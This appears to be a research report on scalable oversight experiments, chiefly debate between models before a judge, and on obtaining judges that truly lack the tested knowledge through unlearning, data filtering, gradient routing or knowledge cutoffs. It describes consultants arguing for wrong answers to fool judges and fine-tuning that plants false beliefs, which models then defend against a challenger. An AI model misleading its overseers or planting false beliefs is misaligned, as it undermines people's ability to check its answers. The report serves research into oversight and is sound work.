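# Model judges that truly lack the knowledge under test: unlearning, data exclusion and knowledge cutoffs

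## Why oversight experiments need a judge who does not know the answer

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It is needed because much of the training of current models relies on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person marks the better of two answers, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. This depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. When raters can't check the answers, they begin to reward whatever looks right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes scalable oversight as a search for training protocols that use AI's own growing abilities to keep human feedback accurate.

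Suppose a person with no medical training has to decide whether a patient on the blood thinner warfarin can safely take ibuprofen for a sore knee. (It is generally unsafe, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding.) An AI system offers an answer, but the person cannot check it from memory, and a confident wrong answer reads much like a right one. Oversight research looks for procedures that would let this person reach the right verdict anyway, so its experiments need a judge, human or model, who also doesn't know the answer.

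### Debate and consultancy

The most studied procedure is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a game between two AI systems. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

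Irving and colleagues give an example of how a judge could settle a question far beyond its own ability. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until the range holds a single number, which the judge checks to see if it is prime. The judge settles the question with some addition and subtraction and one easy test, without counting the primes. In complexity theory, a judge who checks a single answer directly can handle the class NP (problems whose solutions are quick to verify), while a judge of a perfectly played debate can handle PSPACE, which theorists believe is far larger. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since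 real judges and arguments are much less tidy.

Experiments with language models use a simpler version. The experimenter takes a question with two candidate answers and assigns one to each of two models, usually copies of the same model. The models argue for their answers over a fixed number of rounds, often three, and then the judge picks one. In this report, "judge" always means the person or model that picks the answer.

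Debate is usually compared with consultancy, a baseline that later work credits to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). One model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. The experimenter assigns the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so always believing the consultant gives the judge 50% accuracy. Kenton and colleagues use consultancy to imitate a worst case of learning from human feedback, in which raters cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They concede that this probably makes it an easy baseline to beat. A harder baseline is the judge's blind accuracy, which is how often it answers correctly from the question alone. A debate helps only if it raises the judge's accuracy above that level.

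### Why a model often takes the judge's place

The obvious way to test an oversight protocol is to recruit people who lack the expertise the task requires. Samuel Bowman and colleagues built a research programme around this idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They call it sandwiching, because the AI system is better at the task than the non-experts but worse than the experts. The non-experts work with the system under the protocol, and the experts' answers are used to check theirs.

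Human judges are slow and expensive, though, and they remember what they learned from earlier questions. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) collected 6,476 human judgements on questions about short stories. Judging one question teaches a person something about the story, so they could use each story only once per person, which left them with 200 suitable questions. A model judge starts every question afresh. The right kind of non-expert can also be hard to find. A team at New York University hired five non-coders to judge debates about code. Its *NYU code debates update postmortem* explains that a valid experiment needs a gap in expertise wide enough for the AI to exploit. The team took it as a sign of such a gap if a consultant arguing for the wrong answer could often fool the judge.

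Kenton and colleagues replaced the non-experts with language models to save money and time. They covered nine tasks and made about five million model calls, a scale that would not be feasible with human judges.

Model judges can also be used outside experiments. Irving and colleagues already expected human time to run short and developers to train a model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether debate helps a weaker judge label a stronger model's answers for training.

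However, a model judge is useful in these experiments only to the extent that it resembles the person it replaces. The person in the warfarin example has never studied medicine, but almost any capable language model has in effect learned what medical textbooks teach.

### What the judge has already read

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. To predict medical text well, the model has to learn a good deal of medicine.

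Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model a usable assistant. It includes training on example conversations and human ratings, and often on tasks that a program can score.

Fine-tuning is the more general term for training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it as part of post-training, and outsiders use it to adapt a released model to their own purposes.

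Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately. Post-training mostly brings out those capabilities in a form people can use. A model post-trained to decline medical questions still has medical knowledge in its weights.

A trained model can answer a question using knowledge stored in its weights or the prompt, which is the text it receives along with the question. An experimenter controls every word of the prompt but has very little control over what the weights store. The experiment is meant to measure what the debate transcript, which the judge receives in its prompt, contributes to the verdict, but a correct verdict doesn't show whether the judge relied on the transcript or on stored knowledge.

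A model judge can therefore answer from stored knowledge instead of the transcript. A capable model given the warfarin question and a blank transcript will very likely answer correctly, because its training data included the same warning in many leaflets and web pages. Choosing obscure topics only partly solves this problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific developments that few laypeople follow, and their model judges were still right about 80% of the time before any debate, compared with 48% for people. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge that already knows the answer can ignore the transcript entirely. Human judges also have stored knowledge, which probably contributed to some earlier positive results, according to *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight*.

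### The usual workarounds

The most common way to keep the judge from knowing the answer is to ask about a text that only the debaters can read. The standard source is QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on long texts. Khan and colleagues took science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens from it. Their debaters quoted from the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the original word for word. The judge saw only the transcript. Hiding the story worked well, since the model judges had a blind accuracy of 48%, no better than chance, and reached 76% after debate. Researchers still use this design, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025).

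The judge, though, lacks only knowledge of one story. It has the background it needs to understand that story, and a quotation can often settle the point. Few disputes in medicine are like this, because the evidence is spread over a whole literature and its meaning depends on background that the non-expert also lacks. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story, and that stronger models may hold knowledge that no tool can easily cite or verify. Kenton and colleagues call the judge's limitation in this design artificial and would prefer a gap that comes from real differences in ability, including factual knowledge.

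A smaller model used as the judge knows less, but it also reads and reasons less well, and the experimenter cannot reduce one without the other. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate before judges of several sizes. On tasks where the judge could not see the article, debate helped every judge except the smallest, Gemma 7B. On questions that involved no article, Gemma did worse after reading the debate than when it answered alone. Khan and colleagues found that weaker judges were easily misled by trivial features of one side's argument.

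A small model is not reliably ignorant either. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B, with about four billion parameters, answered 72% of the questions correctly before the debate and 48% after it. This is close to the opposite of what an experimenter wants, because the judge already knew many of the answers and abandoned some of them after reading the arguments. The LessWrong post *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, notes that the weaker model has to be competent enough to take part, which limits how wide the gap between the two models can be.

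Telling a strong model to act ignorant takes only one more sentence in the prompt and would keep the judge's reasoning intact, but the model's stored knowledge still influences its answer.

The most direct test is a forecasting study, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions about real events and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. Some of the events had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably read the outcome. The rest had resolved after all the models' data ended. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups. It closed only 48% of the gap between them, as measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0).

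Li and colleagues found a gap between two models that the difficulty of predicting later events cannot explain. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. On these questions, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although the two were about level on events that neither could have read about. The comparison covers only these two models.

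Reading the model's reasoning does not solve the problem either. Models trained specifically to reason had a larger gap than the other models, yet their explanations contained no forbidden reference in 98.8% of cases, so an experimenter who read them would have passed these models.

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a task with no right answers. They had models play survey respondents and told each one that it had never heard of a product, such as psyllium husk. The respondents never claimed to know the product when asked, yet they rated real products with a good record about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented products with similar names. The effect is small, and some of it may come from the sound of the names, which the researchers could match only imperfectly. Still, it suggests that when a model says it doesn't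 know something, this is poor evidence that the knowledge isn't shaping its judgement.

Some models do not even appear ignorant when asked to play someone who is. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) used DeepSeek R1 for its simulated users because it could not get Claude or GPT-5 to reply that they did not know. Misunderstanding the role is apparently not the cause. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), most open-weight models correctly identified what their character could perceive, but most of their replies still used information the character could not have.

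### Routes to real ignorance

These experiments need a judge that knows no medicine but reads and reasons well. Suppose it hears the warfarin debate. One side explains that warfarin slows clotting, that ibuprofen interferes with platelets and irritates the stomach lining, and that taking both makes bleeding more likely. The other replies that ibuprofen must be safe because shops sell it without a prescription. The judge cannot confirm the claim about platelets, but it can notice that the second side has not addressed taking the drugs together. Medicine is the target domain here, the body of knowledge the judge is meant to lack. Everything else, from biology to ordinary inference, is retained knowledge.

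Something like this judge already exists on a small scale. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on text with the medical content filtered out. The largest scored around chance on medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were studying how to keep dangerous capabilities out of models, using medicine as a harmless substitute, and did not ask the models to judge debates.

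There are four main ways to obtain a judge that lacks the knowledge under test. Unlearning trains a finished model further until it can no longer answer medical questions. Data filtering removes the medical documents, or only the medical tokens inside documents, before pretraining begins. Gradient routing trains the model on everything but directs what it learns from medical text mainly into one designated part of the network, which the experimenter can later switch off. In the last approach, the experimenter leaves the model unchanged and asks about a drug trial that reported its results after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The judge then still knows medicine and lacks only the trial's result.

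## How a judge's own knowledge distorts the result

An experimenter could skip all four routes and use an ordinary model as the judge, measure its blind accuracy, run the debates, and credit debate with any gain in accuracy. But subtracting blind accuracy does not reliably correct for what the judge already knew. It can make a large benefit look small, or show a benefit when the arguments contributed nothing.

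### A large benefit that looks small

In a hypothetical experiment, a judge knows the answers to 70 of 100 two-choice medical questions. It guesses on the other 30 and gets half of them right, so its blind accuracy is 85%. If debate raises its accuracy on those 30 questions from 50% to 80%, it gets 24 of them right instead of 15. If it also keeps the 70 answers it knew, its overall accuracy is 94%. The measured gain is then only 9 points, even though debate raised accuracy by 30 points on the questions the judge didn't know.

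The judge may not keep all 70 correct answers, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer can persuade it to abandon a right one. If this happens on a tenth of the questions it knew, it loses 7 answers and finishes at 87%. The 30-point benefit now appears as 2 points.

In general, let *k* be the share of answers the judge knows, *g* the gain in accuracy on the questions it doesn't know, and *m* the share of known answers that debate talks it out of. The measured change is

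(1 − *k*) × *g* − *k* × *m*

which in the example is 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.02. The table keeps *g* at 30 points and varies what the judge knows.

| Answers the judge knows | Blind accuracy | After debate, if it keeps every known answer | After debate, if it loses a tenth of them | Measured change in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 80% | +30 |
| 30% | 65% | 86% | 83% | +18 |
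| 50% | 75% | 90% | 85% | +10 |
| 70% | 85% | 94% | 87% | +2 |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 89% | −6 |

In the last row, debate appears to lower the judge's score, although it would still add 30 points to the score of a judge who knew none of the answers.

A small difference also takes many more questions to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages (with separate questions in each condition, 5% significance and 80% power), detecting a rise from 50% to 80% takes about 36 questions per condition, while detecting a rise from 85% to 87% takes about 4,700.

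One possible correction is to measure the share of the judge's errors that debate removed. This works if the judge keeps everything it knew. Going from 85% to 94% accuracy removes 60% of the errors, as does going from 50% to 80%. But if the judge also loses some answers it knew, the figure drops to 13%.

Recording each verdict before and after the debate is more informative, though it doesn't fully solve the problem. In the 87% case, the experimenter would see 12 wrong answers become right and 10 right answers become wrong. Seven of those 10 were answers the judge knew and three were lucky guesses, but the experimenter couldn't tell which from the record.

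### A benefit that the arguments did not produce

The opposite error arises because a question alone may not bring out everything a model has stored. Suppose another judge has 40 of the 100 answers in its weights, but the questions alone trigger none of them. It guesses on every question and scores 50%, so it appears to know nothing about the subject. Then it reads a transcript that mentions platelets, the stomach lining and the name of an old drug trial, and these words prompt it to recall the 40 answers. It guesses on the remaining 60, gets 30 right, and finishes at 70%.

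The experimenter attributes the 20 points to debate, but the judge recalled the answer without weighing any argument. A list of the same technical terms, without the reasoning, might have worked just as well. A person who has never studied medicine has nothing to recall, so the result is weak evidence about the people the judge stands in for.

Blind accuracy, the judge's score before the debate, cannot rule this out. Carro and colleagues treat it as a direct test of whether the judge already knows the answer, but that holds only if a bare question draws out all the judge's relevant knowledge. The next section describes other tests for finding the rest. Both errors can also occur in one experiment and partly cancel out, so a result can look believable even when the judge's knowledge has distorted it.

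Changing the metric does not remove the difficulty either. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. A protocol in which the judge always believes the model would score well because current models mostly tell the truth, even though it provides no oversight. They propose the agent score difference, which compares how strongly the judge believes an agent arguing for the true answer with how strongly it believes one arguing for the false answer. If the judge gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

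But a judge that already knows the answer and ignores the agents might give the true answer a probability of 0.95 and the false one 0.05, whichever agent is speaking. The difference in log probability is about 2.9, so the protocol gets a very high score even though it contributed nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare each protocol with the judge's unaided score, but this is the same subtraction as before and has the same weaknesses.

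### Tasks with and without a hidden text

If stored knowledge hides the benefit of debate, debate should help most when the debaters have information the judge cannot know. Kenton and colleagues compared tasks with and without such information in 2024, using models that are now old. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced them all to two choices. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Five had no hidden text and covered college-level subjects, grade-school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and very hard science questions. The ninth combined text with images.

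Debate helped most judges when there was a hidden text, but the benefit largely disappeared without one. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after debate (p = 0.037), and the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 could have been chance (p = 0.1). Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself and did worse than when it answered alone.

The arithmetic predicts this pattern, but other explanations are possible. In the hidden-text tasks, a tool checked the debaters' quotations, so debate also gave the judge reliable evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the judge evidence rather than from helping it check an answer.

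Kenton and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by using two versions of GPQA, a collection of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In one, the judge and debaters had only the question. In the other, the debaters also received an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which they could quote. The subject stays the same, but the second version both gives the debaters more information and gives the judge checked quotations, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated.

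Hiding a text from a judge doesn't guarantee that the judge lacks the knowledge in it, either. Another of the three tasks used yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and Kenton and colleagues warn that models probably already have much of this knowledge. They also suspect that developers' fine-tuning prepares models to answer questions directly but gives them little practice at judging debates, which would lower the results after debate even if the judge had no knowledge of the material.

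### The same debates before people and models

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues addresses the problem more directly because people and models judged the same kind of debate. For each of ten topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Every judge gave a verdict before and after reading the debate.

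The study collected 507 human judgements across five experiments. Its main result comes from the 92 people who each judged one debate alone and were then asked about the same statements again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). A separate group of 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

These people already had beliefs about the topic. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half held a false general belief, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. That half started at 20% and reached 44% after debate, while the others went from 62% to 70%. Much of the overall gain therefore came from correcting misconceptions, which is a different task from informing someone who has no view.

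The models started far higher. GPT-5.2 was right 84.85% of the time before debate and 90.40% afterwards (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant (p = .068). GPT-4o and two Gemini models also started above 85%, and none of them changed significantly. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The facts behind the true statements were probably in the models' training data, so debate gave them little new information.

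The published percentages make it possible to work out how often each judge changed its mind.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 4 of 38 (10.5%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 162 of 190 (85.3%) | 17 of 162 (10.5%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 168 of 198 (84.8%) | 2 of 168 (1.2%) | 13 of 30 (43%) | 90.4% |

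People and Claude gave up the same share of their right answers, but Claude had many more to lose. A judge with the people's switching rates that started at Claude's 85.3% would lose 9 points, gain 5, and finish at about 81.5%. The rates that produced a 16-point gain for people would therefore produce a loss of almost 4 points. Claude's own switching rates, applied to a judge starting at 41.3%, would produce a gain of about 6 points.

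This projection is only an illustration, because it assumes that the rates would stay the same at a different starting point, and they probably would not. Many of the people's right answers were guesses, which are easier to give up than an answer that appeared many times in a model's training data. The few questions that a broadly trained model gets wrong may also be unusually hard to correct. The model figures also rest on few cases, since Claude started with only 28 wrong answers.

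Carro and colleagues also lowered the models' starting accuracy by putting a true or a false general belief into their instructions. Average accuracy before debate fell to between 50% and 54% for the five commercial models, leaving plenty of room to improve. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose by about 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, but accuracy barely changed for the other three. High starting accuracy may therefore not be the whole explanation for small gains.

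But these models still had the knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 92% of the questions correctly without a false belief in its instructions, 3.5% with one, and 20.2% with one after debate. The better arguments may have persuaded it. It may also have fallen back on what it already knew, particularly since the instructions allowed it to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The experiment may therefore be an example of the second error.

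The comparison between people and models is similarly limited because they differ in much more than what they know. People started with misconceptions of their own, and they probably read an argument differently from a model trained mainly to answer questions. The order of the arguments, which has little to do with stored knowledge, strongly affected the small open models. Gemma-3-4B was right after 67.7% of debates when the true side came first, but after only 27.3% when it came second. Carro and colleagues attribute the fall in these models' accuracy mainly to the debates in which the true side came second. Isolating the effect of prior knowledge would require two versions of one model that differ only in whether they know the subject, which the study didn't have.

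A model judge can be more accurate than a layperson because it knows more about the topic, even if it is no better at judging arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gave model judges human profiles and beliefs about COVID-19. With debate, these judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people, and the paper concludes that they provide more reliable oversight. But the gap could come from what the models learned about the pandemic in training. Carro and colleagues found a similar gap between people and models in final accuracy when they gave their models no induced belief, and attributed it to what the models already knew.

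### People also answer from memory

Human judges can distort an experiment in the same way. In an early sandwiching study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked with a language model answered more questions correctly than people working alone or the model alone. The participants said they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which sounded like genuine oversight.

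In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined transcripts of people's conversations with a model. On MMLU, a broad test of factual and academic knowledge, people took an average of 4.52 turns in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.60 in those that ended in a wrong one (p = .013). People did best when they asked the model nothing. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

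As a made-up example, suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions, and the model is right 75% of the time, equally often on questions the person knows and doesn't know. By answering what they know and otherwise copying the model, the person scores 30% plus three-quarters of the remaining 70%, or 82.5%. That is 7.5 points better than the model and 17.5 better than the 65% the person would get by guessing on the questions they don't know, yet the person hasn't caught any errors by examining the model's reasoning. If the model improves to 95%, the advantage over it falls to 1.5 points, so the method fails just when oversight becomes important.

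The transcripts don't prove that people followed this strategy. Harder questions lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers, so difficulty alone could produce the pattern. However, Recchia and colleagues found no such relationship for questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full and could not have known beforehand. They also ran their own small experiment with 192 people, using questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban that were chosen to be too hard for most participants to answer unaided. The model alone scored 75%, and people talking with it scored 69% (p = .003). People who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73%, no better than the model alone. The advantage over the model disappeared when people could contribute little knowledge of their own, although the model and the questions were also different.

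### Is missing knowledge the right gap to imitate?

A judge that lacks medical facts is still a poor stand-in for a person supervising a superhuman system. Such a system would probably also reason better than its supervisor, and perhaps think of strategies the supervisor would never consider. The judge might follow every step of an argument about warfarin but fail completely when the reasoning is too hard for it. Kenton and colleagues object that hiding a text is an artificial limit, and the same objection applies to removing a judge's knowledge.

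Some experiments study this other gap directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with that answer. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy by 7 to 16 points, on a score that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct answer, and debate did not help. The result also depended on whether the judge checked the critic's claims or accepted them as testimony. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues created another gap by giving the arguing models a calculator that the judge lacked. On 100 grade-school mathematics questions, debate rewarded honest answers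 more than the judge's unaided verdicts did.

The objection is therefore largely right for code and logic, where removing facts from the judge would accomplish little. Medicine is different, because a judge that already knows the answer reveals little about how it handles arguments, hard or easy. Using a generally weaker model as the judge doesn't reliably fix this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by Carro and several of the same colleagues, used weaker judges and lists the small knowledge gap between judge and debaters among its limitations.

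When a judge truly lacks the facts, an experimenter can keep its ignorance fixed and change one other thing at a time, such as the strength of the debaters or how well the judge reasons.

Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about formal logic in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer, and found that 11 of the failures came from the judge's own logical errors. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge didn't take this into account. A judge chosen for sound reasoning would probably avoid many of these mistakes, so an experiment that removed only its medical knowledge could overstate how well debate works against systems that reason better than their supervisors.

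## What ignorance has to mean, and how to test for it

A judge without medical knowledge has to meet two conditions. Given only the warfarin question, it should do no better than chance, or than the guess of a person who has never studied medicine. Given the question and a clear explanation of how the two drugs interact, it should follow the explanation and answer correctly. A model that gets everything wrong because its training damaged it meets only the first condition, so it is useless as a judge.

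In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions with one set of questions. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with instructions to make each one hard for a non-expert without the abstract but easy with it. The model gets only the question in the closed-book test, and the abstract as well in the open-book test. An ignorant but capable judge should score near chance closed-book and high open-book.

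### Four states of a fact

A low closed-book score does not show why the judge failed. The fact may be absent from its weights, in which case the judge can only guess until the prompt supplies the answer or evidence for it.

A model may store a fact but fail to express it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions for which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every wrong answer when given candidates to score. Whether a model expresses a fact can also depend on the form of the request. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model that had learned facts from ordinary statements got none of them right when the request took the form of a list. Copying in the internal state that the statement form produces raised accuracy to 96.3%. Copying the list form's state into the statement form cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

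Ordinary models often store facts that they cannot give directly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when they saw the original text up to the answer. But without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to answer reliably across four phrasings of the question for 25–33% of the facts. With reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not give directly. A judge that will reason during the experiment should therefore also reason when tested for ignorance.

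A judge can also infer a missing fact from related ones. A judge that has never read about warfarin and ibuprofen together may still know what each drug does and work out the danger from that. In that case, the experimenter drew the target domain too narrowly or chose a question that the retained knowledge already answers. The judge is not at fault, since a person with the same background could make the same inference.

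Finally, a false belief may have replaced the fact, so that the judge is confident ibuprofen is safe.

### Why a false belief is not ignorance

Giving a model false beliefs is fairly easy. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, would be expected to use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and most of the plausible false claims did carry over into related tasks. The beliefs also mostly survived four turns in which a second model pointed out contradictions, and the fine-tuned models often tried to convince the second model that it was wrong. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well.

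Such a judge is biased against the side telling the truth. It starts near 0% on the affected questions instead of 50%, so a debate would measure how well arguments correct misconceptions, as it partly did for the people in the study by Carro and colleagues.

False beliefs may also not show up in the average score. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 20 of 100 two-choice questions, holds false beliefs about another 20 and guesses on the remaining 60. It will score about 20 + 30 = 50, the same as an ignorant judge. The experimenter can detect this by asking each question several times, with the two answers in both orders, and recording the probability the judge gives to each answer. This judge will be confident and consistent on the 40 questions where it has true or false beliefs. An ignorant judge should stay near 50% on every question, apart from general habits such as preferring the longer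 answer.

Training on falsehoods doesn't reliably lower a test score either. O'Brien and colleagues made two altered versions of their biology papers, one with subtle errors and one close to nonsense, and mixed them into the last phase of training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the target domain. They suspect the documents taught the models enough biological vocabulary to exploit the wording of the questions.

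### The strict criterion

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Their example uses two worlds that differ only in whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the true year, or 1949, with every document altered to match. The same model is trained in each world and then put through the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure removes the fact completely, nobody who examines the final weights can do better than guess which world they came from. The weights may still differ because training is partly random, but not because the year differed.

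In symbols, let *Y* be the answer, *θ* the weights after training and *U* the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely, the uncertainty about *Y* is one bit. Weights that always reveal the year carry the whole bit, and weights that leave the odds at 50:50 carry none. The same definition works for a model that never saw the fact, with the filtered model's weights in place of *U*(*θ*).

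Deeb and Roger restrict the criterion to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no procedure could remove that inference without removing a lot of other knowledge. The warfarin question doesn't meet this restriction because general pharmacology is enough to suggest the answer. For questions like it, the better standard is the score of people who lack the relevant training. If laypeople get 58% of a set of two-choice questions right, a judge that also scores 58% is ignorant enough for the test.

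The criterion is also stricter than an oversight experiment needs. The experiment only requires that no transcript the judge reads makes it recall the fact from its weights. But an experimenter cannot test every possible transcript in advance, and debaters trained to win may find one that triggers this recall.

### Multiple-choice questions

The usual test is a set of multiple-choice questions, on which an ignorant judge should score 50% with two options and 25% with four. But the wording of the options often reveals the answer. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models given the options without the question scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, which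 left 868.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how often clues in the answer options are enough to identify the right one, by training a small model to choose without seeing the question.

| Question set | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions, two options) | 50% | 83% |
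| MMLU (four options) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version, ten options) | 10% | 41% |

The problem seems worse when a language model writes the wrong options, as one did for many in MMLU-Pro. Language models also often write the false answers used in oversight experiments.

Some of this accuracy may reflect knowledge. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that models could sometimes reconstruct the missing question from its options. A well-informed model may also recognise which option is a true statement. Removing every question that such a model answers correctly from the options alone can therefore discard some good questions.

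Models also don't necessarily use the clues. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 commonsense questions to expose reliance on them and found no such reliance in 12 models that saw both the question and the options. But those models presumably had relevant knowledge. A judge without it has little besides the wording to use, so it may rely on the wording more.

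The simplest control is to give the judge the options without the question. If it scores 56% with or without the question, there is no sign that it has any knowledge of the subject. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses a related control that pairs each question with the options of another question, so a model that uses the question should fall to chance. It also reports that a rule that ignores the question would score 28.1%, where chance was 25.0%.

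A chance-level score shows only that a judge does not pick the right option when asked directly. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) concludes that evaluations based mainly on multiple choice often overstate how well unlearning worked. A model can also score low because it is unfamiliar with the format. O’Brien and colleagues checked for this by training an ordinary model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents. Both gained only about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format could not explain the gap between them.

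### Completion questions and worked examples

A completion test, usually called a cloze test, hides the options from the model. The experimenter takes each candidate answer in turn and computes how probable the model finds that text as a continuation of the question. Longer texts are less probable simply because they contain more tokens, so the experimenter divides the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length:

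score(*a*) = log Pr(*a* | question) / length of *a*

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Because the model can't compare the options, it can't use shortcuts such as looking for the odd one out. Questions with options like "all of the above" can't be asked this way, so O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 of the WMDP-Bio questions.

A score above chance on this test is better evidence of knowledge than the same score on multiple choice, though a model can still choose a phrase just because it is familiar. A score at chance is weaker evidence of ignorance, since the test is hard even for models that know the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 72% of the full multiple-choice set right but only 46% of the completion questions. The experimenter therefore needs to compare the score with that of an unaltered model. If the unaltered model barely beats chance, the test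 cannot distinguish a judge that knows the subject from one that doesn't.

Worked examples are easy to add to either test. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 other questions with their correct answers in the prompt before the real question. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give and can overcome a learned tendency to avoid the subject. If the score stays at chance, unfamiliarity with the task probably isn't the reason. If it rises, the model probably had relevant knowledge stored, unless the examples contain related facts or reveal a pattern in how the right answers are phrased.

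### Probes of internal activations

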